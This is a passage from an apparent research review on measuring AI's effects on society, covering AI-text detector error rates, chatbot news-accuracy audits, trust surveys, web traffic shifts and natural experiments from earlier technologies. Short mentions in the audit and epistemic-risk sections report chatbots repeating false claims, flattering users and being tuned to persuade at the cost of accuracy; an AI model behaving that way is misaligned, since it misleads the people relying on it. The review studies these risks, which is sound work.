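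When AI text is rare, the estimate of its true share depends almost entirely on specificity. If specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the same 6% flagged would imply a true share of 2.5%, and if it were 94%, zero. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. With 35% flagged and 95% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 85% to 75% raises the estimate from 37.5% to about 43%.

A constant error rate does less damage to trends. The false alarms cancel out when researchers compare two years, leaving

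$$\text{change in true share} = \frac{\text{change in flagged share}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Since the denominator is below 1, the raw trend understates the real one. But error rates may change. Newer models may write in ways that an old detector misses, and people may pick up AI's habits. Yakura and colleagues found in 2024 that academic speakers on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release. If human prose drifts in the same direction, detectors will show growth in AI writing that hasn't happened.

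A detector's specificity is fairly easy to measure, because any page archived before 2022 is almost certainly human work. Visokay and colleagues tested their main detector on 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. Relying on the 1% figure would have led to overestimates of the AI share, most of all on bilingual pages.

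Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled collection of AI-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues relied on test collections of texts known to be AI-written or not. They excluded one that resembled the detector's training data, because including it would have raised the apparent sensitivity from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English. Since it raises almost no false alarms, each percentage point of text it flags implies about 2.8 points of AI text, and any error in the sensitivity figure affects the estimate. Their estimate of 17% for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than their 33% for English-only pages.

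They used a Bayesian model that estimates the error rates and the AI share together, rather than inserting fixed error rates into the formula. The model makes separate estimates for different kinds of pages and carries the uncertainty through to the result. Their 95% interval for August 2026 runs from 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval is this narrow partly because the model assumes that sensitivity on web pages is close to sensitivity in the test collections. They explain that without such an assumption, the model couldn't distinguish a later change in sensitivity from a change in the AI share. Old web pages can't be used to measure sensitivity because they contain almost no AI text.

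### Why the same detector gives different answers

Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues used the same open detector on the same archive, one month apart. One found AI text in 10% of English pages and the other in 33% of English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues criticise the Pew study for not correcting the detector's errors, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. With 99% specificity and a sensitivity of 72%, which the detector achieved on one of the test collections, Pew's 10% becomes

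$$\frac{0.10 + 0.99 - 1}{0.72 + 0.99 - 1} \approx 13\%$$

It would rise to 33% only if the detector had missed more than 70% of AI pages. That is possible with a strict threshold, and Pew's false-alarm rate on old pages, 1% compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues, suggests that its threshold was much stricter. Pages only edited with AI would be the easiest to miss. The studies also fed the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with little of it, whereas Pew used the archive's text version of the whole page, including menus and notices that could make an AI-written article harder to detect.

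Pew Research Center got similar totals when it checked its results with a more accurate commercial detector, but this is weaker support than it seems because Pew had chosen its threshold to match that detector. Whether 10% or 33% is the better figure depends on how much AI involvement a text needs to be counted. For tracking change, that choice matters less than keeping the same definition, threshold and text from year to year.

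### What people actually read

These figures count every page equally, regardless of how many people visit it. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six groups according to how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes hair salons and dog-walking services. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. The shares for .gov and .edu pages were also well below average, at about 6% each. If people mostly read central sites, AI's share of what they read is well below its share of pages. However, links are only a rough guide to readership, and many people may see an obscure page because a search engine or chatbot draws on it.

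For news, Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI pages are less accurate. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each sampled page, and 50 people recruited online checked them against established sources. The share of false claims was no higher in months when more of the new pages were AI-written (correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27). Most American adults in their survey believed that false information was becoming more common as AI text spread.

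The accuracy test could easily have missed a real change. Each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. Even if each month's error rate were measured perfectly, 33 months of data would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.47 or stronger. Noise in the monthly error rates would make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

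Dolezal and colleagues found that new pages were more similar in meaning and more positive in tone in months with more AI text. They also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages. This direct comparison is better evidence than the monthly correlation that AI is making pages more similar. Variety is part of information quality, so the web may be getting worse in this respect even if its error rate is stable.

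### Repeated audits of AI answers

People who ask a chatbot about the news may never see the pages behind its answer. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes the Reuters Institute's finding that 10% of respondents now use AI chatbots for news, up from 7% in 2025. Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports a higher figure for Britain from the communications regulator Ofcom, though surveys that word the question differently aren't directly comparable.

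The largest audit of such answers, by the EBU and BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025). If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. An update that brought Gemini to that level could therefore have lowered the overall figure by about ten points, without any change in the assistants that most people used.

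The study followed one by the BBC that found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024. The 51% and 45% figures don't establish a trend, because the first comes from one broadcaster and the second from 22. The EBU warns against comparing them directly, though it does report some improvement since the first study. Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, which suggests that no newer results were available.

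The four assistants answered the same questions, so their errors probably overlap. Assuming a design effect of 2 to account for this, another round of 2,709 answers could detect a change as small as about 5 points. Progress in AI could easily produce a change that large within a year, so audits can track the accuracy of answers much faster than surveys can track trust.

The size of the increase in false answers in NewsGuard's audits depends on whether refusals are counted. NewsGuard tests ten chatbots on false claims circulating in the news, sometimes with prompts that deliberately ask for a false story. The chatbots repeated the claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of responses that corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among questions they did answer,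 the false share rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of 9 percentage points rather than 17.

More recent tests are more favourable. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the testers put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. In one, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. Chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results, which people see without choosing to use AI, fared worse.

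Unlike most audits, this test had a comparison group. That matters because an error rate of 10% would be better than some people's previous sources but worse than a careful newspaper. But the test's 30 questions were about foreign propaganda, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on ordinary questions, such as when a benefit is paid or whether a train strike is going ahead.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series on more everyday subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored responses to 22 of them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules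 from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Full Fact repeats its 22 questions daily, so it can tell a lasting change from a chatbot's day-to-day variation, which a single round wouldn't show. But repetition doesn't make the questions more representative. If companies learn which questions the auditors use and correct those answers, scores will improve more than ordinary answers do. An auditor could keep some questions fixed and secret to measure change, and draw new ones each round from what people actually ask.

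### Trust in sources

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, ran its State of the Facts survey in 2019, 2020, 2024 and 2026. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in information from the federal government has fallen sharply since 2024. The survey measures how much people trust sources and how hard they find it to tell what is true. It doesn't measure whether the sources or the respondents' beliefs are accurate. When someone stops trusting an unreliable source, they become better informed, but the survey records a loss of trust.

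These are the shares who trusted each kind of information "a great deal" or "quite a bit":

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government, on health care | 22% | 26% | 16% |
| Federal government, on the environment | 16% | 21% | 12% |
| Federal government, on elections and politics | 15% | 22% | 13% |
| National newspapers | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| National TV networks | 24% | 22% | 22% |
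| Public TV or radio | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Social media | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| AI chatbots | not asked | 3% | 7% |

About 1,000 people answered each time. With the 2026 margin of error of 4.1 points, the minimum detectable change is nearly 7 points for shares of around 20%, so the falls of 9 or 10 points in the first three rows are unlikely to be chance. AI probably did not cause them. Trust in newspapers and television held steady, but it should have fallen too if AI had made people doubt everything they read. Trust in federal information also rose between 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, and 2024, under Joe Biden, then fell after Trump returned to office. Trust in federal information about elections is only 2 points lower than in 2020.

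The share of people who find it difficult to know whether information is true has barely changed either. It was 28% in both 2024 and 2026, according to AP-NORC's full results. It had fallen from 47% to 30% between 2019 and 2020, so it can change a lot in a year even without AI.

The question most relevant to AI may be whether people are likely to consider something factual if they have seen a photograph or video of it. In 2020, 18% said they were not likely to, compared with 22% in 2024 and 26% in 2026. The rise over the six years is probably not due to chance, though the rise since 2024 could be. Convincing AI images are one plausible reason, and people who are warier of them may well be better informed.

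AP-NORC also found that 11% of adults get information about the government from an AI chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. Only 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable. So some people use chatbots for information they don't fully trust, which makes surveys of trust in AI a poor substitute for measuring what people rely on.

### Traffic to Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and news sites

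Traffic data show more directly whether people have changed their sources. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia in recent months had been about 8% lower than a year earlier. It suggested that AI answers and social media were drawing readers away. The figure depends on how well Wikimedia can tell people from bots, and it had just revised its counts after finding that much of an apparent surge in May and June came from bots built to look human. If AI companies' bots become harder to recognise, the count could rise while real readership falls.

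Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has lost far more activity. Its users posted more than 100,000 questions a month in late 2022 and fewer than 10,000 a month by the end of 2025. The number was already falling before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate AI's effect. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from the comparison. Few other datasets in this field provide such strong evidence that AI caused a change.

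News sites depend on clicks from search engines. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), also at Pew, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Part of the gap may arise because Google shows summaries for questions with short answers, which need fewer clicks anyway. Chatbot users don't follow links much either. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

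Lower traffic need not mean that people are worse informed. If a share $s$ of the information people receive moves from older sources to AI, average accuracy changes by

$$s \times (\text{accuracy of AI} - \text{accuracy of the older sources})$$

Suppose people start getting a tenth of their information from AI instead of from sources that are 90% accurate. If AI is 80% accurate, the average accuracy of their information falls by one percentage point, and if AI is 95% accurate, it rises by half a point. The older sites lose the same number of visits in both cases. A reader who gets a correct fact from a chatbot's summary of a Wikipedia article is no worse informed than one who opened the article. People may also ask chatbots questions they would never have looked up.

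The risk is greater in the long run, because fewer visitors may mean fewer Wikipedia editors and donors, and less revenue for newsrooms. An answer on Stack Overflow is public, so it helps later readers and AI developers, but a chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and that the average quality of posts, judged by other users' votes, hardly changed, so the site was losing good contributions as well as beginners' duplicates. To see whether this makes information worse, researchers would have to track the number of active editors and reporters and the accuracy of new articles, as well as page views.

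### Whether people's beliefs become more accurate

In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) review how AI could damage societies' ability to form accurate beliefs. They propose three main mechanisms and argue that these probably amplify one another.

One mechanism is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harm from chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults and found that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Another mechanism is cognitive offloading, in which people leave thinking to AI and lose skill or knowledge. A third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas narrows.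 The growing similarity of new web pages fits this third mechanism, although it doesn't show that people's beliefs are becoming more similar.

Yang and colleagues also see evidence that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they don't expect this to happen by default. Some of the best evidence comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that used evidence to try to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

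AI also seems to help with ordinary political questions. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,858 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This suggests that people who use a chatbot end up about as well informed as if they had searched the web, and better informed than if they had looked nothing up. National knowledge would therefore improve only if chatbots led many people to research issues they would not otherwise have looked up.

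These experiments are better evidence about factual beliefs than any trend in web pages or trust. They support a fairly optimistic view of chatbots that aim to be accurate and a more worried view of chatbots tuned to persuade. But they measure the effects of only a few conversations. Offloading could take years to appear, and a narrowing of ideas might not lower anyone's score on a factual test.

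Tracking the accuracy of beliefs over the long run requires repeating survey questions that have known answers. The General Social Survey has done this with science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. For a single question, the smallest detectable change between two rounds would be four or five points, about the same as for social trust. Combining several questions into one score would make smaller changes detectable. Knowledge of current affairs is harder to track, because the questions have to change with the news and their difficulty may change too.

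Respondents to online surveys can also ask a chatbot for the answers, so scores might rise even as people remember less. Researchers could instead test one random group under supervision without any tools, and let another use whatever tools they normally would. If offloading memory to tools were the main effect, scores without tools would fall over the years while scores with tools held steady or rose.

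## How the effects of television, broadband and Facebook were identified

The best evidence that ChatGPT drew programmers away from Stack Overflow came from comparing the site with others whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Economists have used the same kind of uneven access to study the social effects of earlier technologies. Mountains blocked television signals to some Indonesian villages, British homes far from a telephone exchange had slow broadband, and American colleges got Facebook in different semesters.

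### Difference-in-differences

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares places in the same way as a panel can compare chatbot users with non-users. Researchers take the change where the technology arrived and subtract the change where it did not:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{with, after}} - Y_{\text{with, before}}) - (Y_{\text{without, after}} - Y_{\text{without, before}})$$

Take two towns, only one of which gets television. In that town, the share of adults who belong to a club falls from 60% to 50%. In the other, it falls from 55% to 52%. The estimated effect of television is

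$$(50 - 60) - (52 - 55) = -7 \text{ points}$$

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without television, membership in the first town would have changed by as much as it did in the second. The towns can start at different levels. If a factory closure would have cut membership in the first town by 8 points anyway, television caused only 2 points of the fall. Nobody can observe what would have happened without television, but researchers can check whether the towns followed similar trends beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

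Dean Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) that trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't parallel on another. If depression rises by a fifth everywhere, a college that starts at 20% gains 4 percentage points and one that starts at 10% gains 2. If only the first college got a new technology in that period, difference-in-differences would attribute 2 percentage points to the technology even if it had no effect. The risk is greater when the groups start far apart.

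### Television in Indonesia

Indonesian television stations place their transmitters to reach the big cities, so a rural village's reception depends largely on whether a mountain is in the way. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, surveyed about 600 villages on Java in 2003 and 2004 and compared villages within the same district. For each additional channel a village could receive, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio combined, the village had about 7% fewer social groups, and adults took part in about 4% fewer types of group.

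Olken asked the same trust question as the GSS. On average, 25% of villagers trusted people in general, and this share was 3.6 percentage points lower for each additional channel. Trust in people from the same neighbourhood hardly changed.

This part of the study compares villages at a single point in time, so villages with good reception might have been less trusting all along. Olken found that reception was largely unrelated to two dozen other village characteristics after he dropped two unusual subdistricts out of 155. But he had no data on villagers' trust from before private television, so he couldn't check whether villages with good and poor reception had been similarly trusting then.

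Olken did have earlier data on group membership. Private stations began free broadcasts in most of Indonesia in 1993, and until then people there could receive only the government channel. Olken compared national surveys from 1991 and 2003 and found that the share of people who took part in any group fell by 2.4 percentage points for each channel gained. When he used only the differences in reception due to terrain, which he estimated with a physical model, the estimated fall was 8 points per channel.

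Both estimates point in the same direction, but both are open to measurement problems because they rely on village heads' reports of which channels people could receive. When Olken used those reports to reanalyse his Java villages, he found no significant effect on viewing time or on the number of groups. He suggests that his own survey was more precise because it asked whether a channel was clear enough to watch.

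In villages with more television channels, fewer people attended meetings about local road projects, but no more of the money went missing.

### Broadband in Britain

*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) followed the same people from before broadband to well afterwards, using the British Household Panel Survey and its successor, Understanding Society. It linked about 20,000 panel members to a map of the telephone network. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when the distance between a home and its exchange made no difference to a call. Broadband later used the same copper wires, but its speed drops quickly with distance, so the location of a 1930s exchange affected who had fast internet in 2005.

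After 2005, when broadband use began to rise quickly, living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange reduced people's likelihood of taking part in a civic or political organisation by 4.7%, or about 1.3 percentage points. The fall was 10% for voluntary service groups and 19% for political parties, in which fewer than 3% of people took part to begin with. Before 2005, distance did not predict changes in participation, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on social trust, meeting friends or talking to neighbours, though they could test these outcomes only up to 2008.

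The result for trust is weak evidence about how broadband affected the people who gained it, because living 1.8 kilometres closer raised the share who reported having broadband at home by only about 0.9 percentage points. Even if getting broadband had made a person 20 points less likely to trust others, average trust would have fallen by only about 0.2 points. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more.

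By the same arithmetic, the main finding is open to question, because participation fell by more than broadband subscriptions rose. Perhaps faster connections mattered most to people who would have had broadband anyway, or distance affected participation in some other way. Geraci and colleagues also warn that many people didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband, so the 0.9 points may be wrong.

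An earlier study of East Germany, where some areas had cable unsuitable for broadband, found that broadband had no significant effect on volunteering or political engagement. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the British and German results differ because Germans were more inclined to use the internet for public affairs, and Britons for shopping and entertainment. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing both results. If it is right, a finding about AI in one country may not hold in another.

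### Facebook at American colleges

Facebook's staggered launch was almost ideal for researchers. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges over the next two and a half years, and admitted the general public only in September 2006. Users needed an email address from a participating college, so it was hard for students to join before their college had access. Once a college had access, about 85% of its students signed up.

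Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the launch dates for 775 colleges, many of them from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that had kept its questions unchanged from 2000 to 2008. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, but the researchers only needed to know whether it was available at a student's college. In simplified form, their model is

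$$Y_{igt} = \alpha_g + \delta_t + \beta F_{gt} + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_{igt}$$

Here $Y_{igt}$ is the mental health of student $i$, whose college belongs to launch group $g$, in survey wave $t$. $F_{gt}$ is 1 if the college already had Facebook and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the effect of its arrival. The other terms work as in the fixed-effects model for household panels, except that $\alpha_g$ is the usual level of the group instead of the person. $\delta_t$ is the effect of the survey wave. In the preferred version, each college has its own usual level.

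Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by 2 percentage points, from 25%.

The standard error was 0.033 SD, ten times what it would have been if the roughly 360,000 students had been split evenly and at random into two groups. An even random split of about 3,700 students would have given the same precision. The standard error was this large because students at the same college share much of what happens to them. The minimum detectable change was about 0.09 SD, slightly more than the estimated effect.

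Eckles considers the design promising but doubts that trends were parallel across colleges. Facebook reached elite universities first and community colleges last, and students in the first group already had worse mental health before the launch, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 SD, and it loses significance if either the first or the last group is left out. The drop could easily be due to chance. Braghieri and colleagues replied that students in the first group had used Facebook longest, so leaving them out could hide part of a real effect. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing elite universities with community colleges.

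Staggered launches can also bias the standard model, which uses colleges that already have Facebook as part of the comparison for colleges that are just getting it. If Facebook's effect grows over time, mental health at the earlier colleges keeps getting worse, which makes the effect at the later ones look too small. Newer methods that leave out these comparisons showed effects that grew from one semester to the next, while the standard model's semester-by-semester results showed no clear effect.

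### How long the answers took

| Technology | Arrival | Last outcome data | Publication | Years from arrival to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private television in Indonesia | 1993 | 2004 | 2009 | 16 |
| Broadband in Britain | Take-off in 2005 | 2017 | 2022 | 17 |
| Facebook at US colleges | 2004 | 2008 | 2022 | 18 |

Olken first circulated results in 2006 and Geraci and colleagues in 2018, both 13 years after the starting date in the table. At the same pace, journals would publish comparable studies of ChatGPT between 2038 and 2040.

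The effects appeared fairly quickly. Geraci and colleagues found that participation was already lower in 2005–2008, and the Facebook study used no survey data from after spring 2008. Much of the delay passed before anyone matched the right survey to the right map or list of dates. Researchers could do this sooner for AI if somebody records who got access and when.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

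Experiments can produce answers faster and don't depend on parallel trends, because researchers randomly assign who loses access. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The study included only people willing to deactivate for $102, which excluded those most attached to Facebook. Those who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 SD) and knew less about the news. Their opinions on political issues became less polarized, but their feelings toward the two parties did not change significantly.

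A much larger experiment followed in 2020, in cooperation with Facebook's owner, Meta. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election, while the control group did so for only the first week. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on affective or issue polarization, and the estimates were precise.

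Emotional effects were also small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 SD among those who deactivated Instagram. The magazine *Reason* (2025) points out that the Instagram effect is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

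The polarization result is strong evidence that six weeks away from Facebook made little difference to how Americans felt about the parties, but much weaker evidence about Facebook's cumulative effect since 2004. In the ANES, the gap between ratings of the two parties has grown by about 1.25 degrees a year since 2000. If Facebook had caused all of that growth, and leaving it stopped the growth without reversing it, six weeks away would have made a difference of only 0.14 degrees. Gentzkow similarly says in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the platforms may have contributed to polarization in the past.

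The setting can also change the direction of an effect. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) ran a deactivation experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook ended up with less regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed.

### Changing what people see

Other experiments in the 2020 project left people on the platforms but changed their feeds. Researchers put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* dates the first papers to July 2023, so even with the company's help, the first results were not public until nearly three years after the election.

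These experiments measured effects relative to Meta's usual feed, which was itself changing. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that emergency measures Meta introduced around the election reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw. The measured effects of the chronological feed might have been different in a year without such measures.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could rearrange posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, so the experiment did not need the platforms' cooperation. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which used AI models to select content. One moved constructive posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones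 that challenged stereotypes about the parties, a fourth replaced them with ones likely to appeal to both sides, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt cooler toward their own party. Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being or news knowledge, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

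Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree reduction with the average increase in polarization over four decades, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the new rankings reversed two and a half years of that increase. At the faster pace since 2000, the reduction would equal a little over one year's increase. The finding is believable because all five estimates pointed in the same direction and an earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a reduction of 2.1 degrees. But the effect is barely statistically significant, and the last survey had 3,739 responses, far fewer than the number of participants.

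The extension also worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed could have a larger effect. The effect could be larger still if politicians and journalists began to write for the new ranking. Experiments on a few thousand users cannot show this.

### Why the dispute continued

Despite this evidence, researchers still disagree about what social media has done to society, partly because the effects are small. The main estimates above run from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD. The GSS, the country's main survey of trust, can detect a change in trust between two rounds only if it is at least 4.9 points, or about 0.10 SD. It would probably miss an effect of the size found at colleges, even if every American experienced it. Such an effect could still matter, because a 2-point rise in depression among tens of millions of people is a lot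 of illness. Researchers who accept the same estimates can therefore still disagree about whether to call the effect tiny or a crisis.

Estimates of small effects also depend more on how researchers analyse the data. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed three large surveys, covering 355,358 teenagers in total, in thousands of defensible ways, varying the measures of technology use, well-being and background. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06. A researcher could report a much stronger link by choosing only the most alarming analyses than by choosing only the mildest. The Facebook study has a similar but smaller problem, because its result is significant with all four launch groups but not if either the first or the last is left out.

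Finally, the effect of leaving a platform on one person may differ from the platform's effect on a society. A student who quits Instagram still lives among friends who organise parties there. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted, on average, about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. An experiment that removes one person at a time could show that leaving makes people unhappy even if they would all be happier without the platform.

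A simple model makes the distinction clearer. If a share $p$ of people adopt a technology, the average change is roughly

$$p \times (d + s)$$

where $d$ is the effect of using it oneself and $s$ is the effect on everyone if all the others use it. An experiment on individuals estimates $d$. Suppose chatbots have no direct effect on their users' trust, but AI-written messages make everybody warier, so that $d$ is 0 and $s$ is −0.10 SD. With 65% of adults using AI every week, average trust falls by 0.065 SD, yet an experiment on individuals finds nothing.

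Facebook became available to whole colleges, so its measured effect there includes both students' own use and use by the people around them. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect on severe depression of 0.07 SD. This is close to the 0.09 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for feeling depressed in their 2018 experiment, which measured only the effect of people's own use. The similarity suggests that most of the harm came from people's own use, although the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. No such comparison exists for AI yet, so finding places that got AI at different times would be valuable.

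### Where access to AI has been uneven

ChatGPT reached most of the world on the same day, so there is no equivalent of Facebook's list of colleges. Some later events did give certain people more or less access than others:

| Event | People affected | Duration | Ways around it | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT block, 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Four weeks | VPNs, other chatbots | Good for online activity, poor for trust or loneliness |
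| Service outages | All users of one service | Usually hours | Other chatbots | Company logs, hardly any surveys |
| Estonia's school scheme | About 20,000 pupils at first | Years | Others can use free chatbots | Depends on surveys from before September 2025 |
| Malta's free subscriptions | Residents who complete a course | One year each | Others can use free chatbots | Small national samples |
| Staged product launches | Whole countries or regions | Weeks to about a year | Other chatbots, VPNs | International surveys, rarely at the right time |
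| Character.AI's age limit | Users under 18 | Since November 2025 | False ages, other apps | Surveys of teenagers |

How much researchers can learn from such an event depends on how many people's use actually changes:

$$\text{effect per person} = \frac{\text{difference in the outcome}}{\text{difference in the share using AI}}$$

If only a small share of people start or stop using AI, even a large effect on them barely changes the population average, as with broadband's effect on trust.

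On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The block was sudden and unrelated to trends in Italians' trust or loneliness, and neighbouring countries provide a comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block to study more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block increased.

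Italy's block on ChatGPT was useful for studying programmers, whose work leaves an hourly record, but it is close to useless for studying loneliness. Suppose that 5% of Italians had been using ChatGPT every week, that the block stopped four-fifths of them from using it, and that four weeks without it changed their loneliness by 0.1 SD. The national average would have changed by 0.004 SD. To detect that with difference-in-differences, researchers would have needed about two million interviews in Italy and two million in a comparison country before the block, and the same numbers again during it.

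Chatbot outages are frequent, and users don't choose them. If one happens during the European working day, Americans can serve as a comparison group because most of them are asleep. But people can switch to another chatbot, and an outage of a few hours is too short to show an effect that builds up over months. The weekly American tracker of partisan feeling has about 140 respondents a day, so comparing one day with the rest of the week could detect only a change of about 0.25 SD or more. That is several times larger than the effects of leaving Facebook for weeks. Outages are better suited to showing what people do instead, such as searching the web or asking a colleague.

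Estonia's national AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. Vocational schools and new tenth-graders were due to join a year later. For that first school year, researchers could in principle compare pupils who had the programme's AI tools with vocational pupils of the same age who were still waiting for them. They would need to have surveyed both groups before the programme began, because the two kinds of school attract different pupils.

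The bigger problem is that teenagers left out of the scheme could still use free chatbots. If the scheme raised weekly use from 70% to 90%, only a fifth of pupils would have changed their use. Surveys of 2,000 pupils in Estonia and 2,000 in Latvia, before and after the scheme, could detect an average change of no less than 0.18 SD, assuming a design effect of 2. The effect on each pupil who changed their use would therefore have to be about 0.9 SD to be detected. Two countries are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as a new school policy in one of them. The scheme is more promising for studying learning, because tests are frequent and how pupils use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

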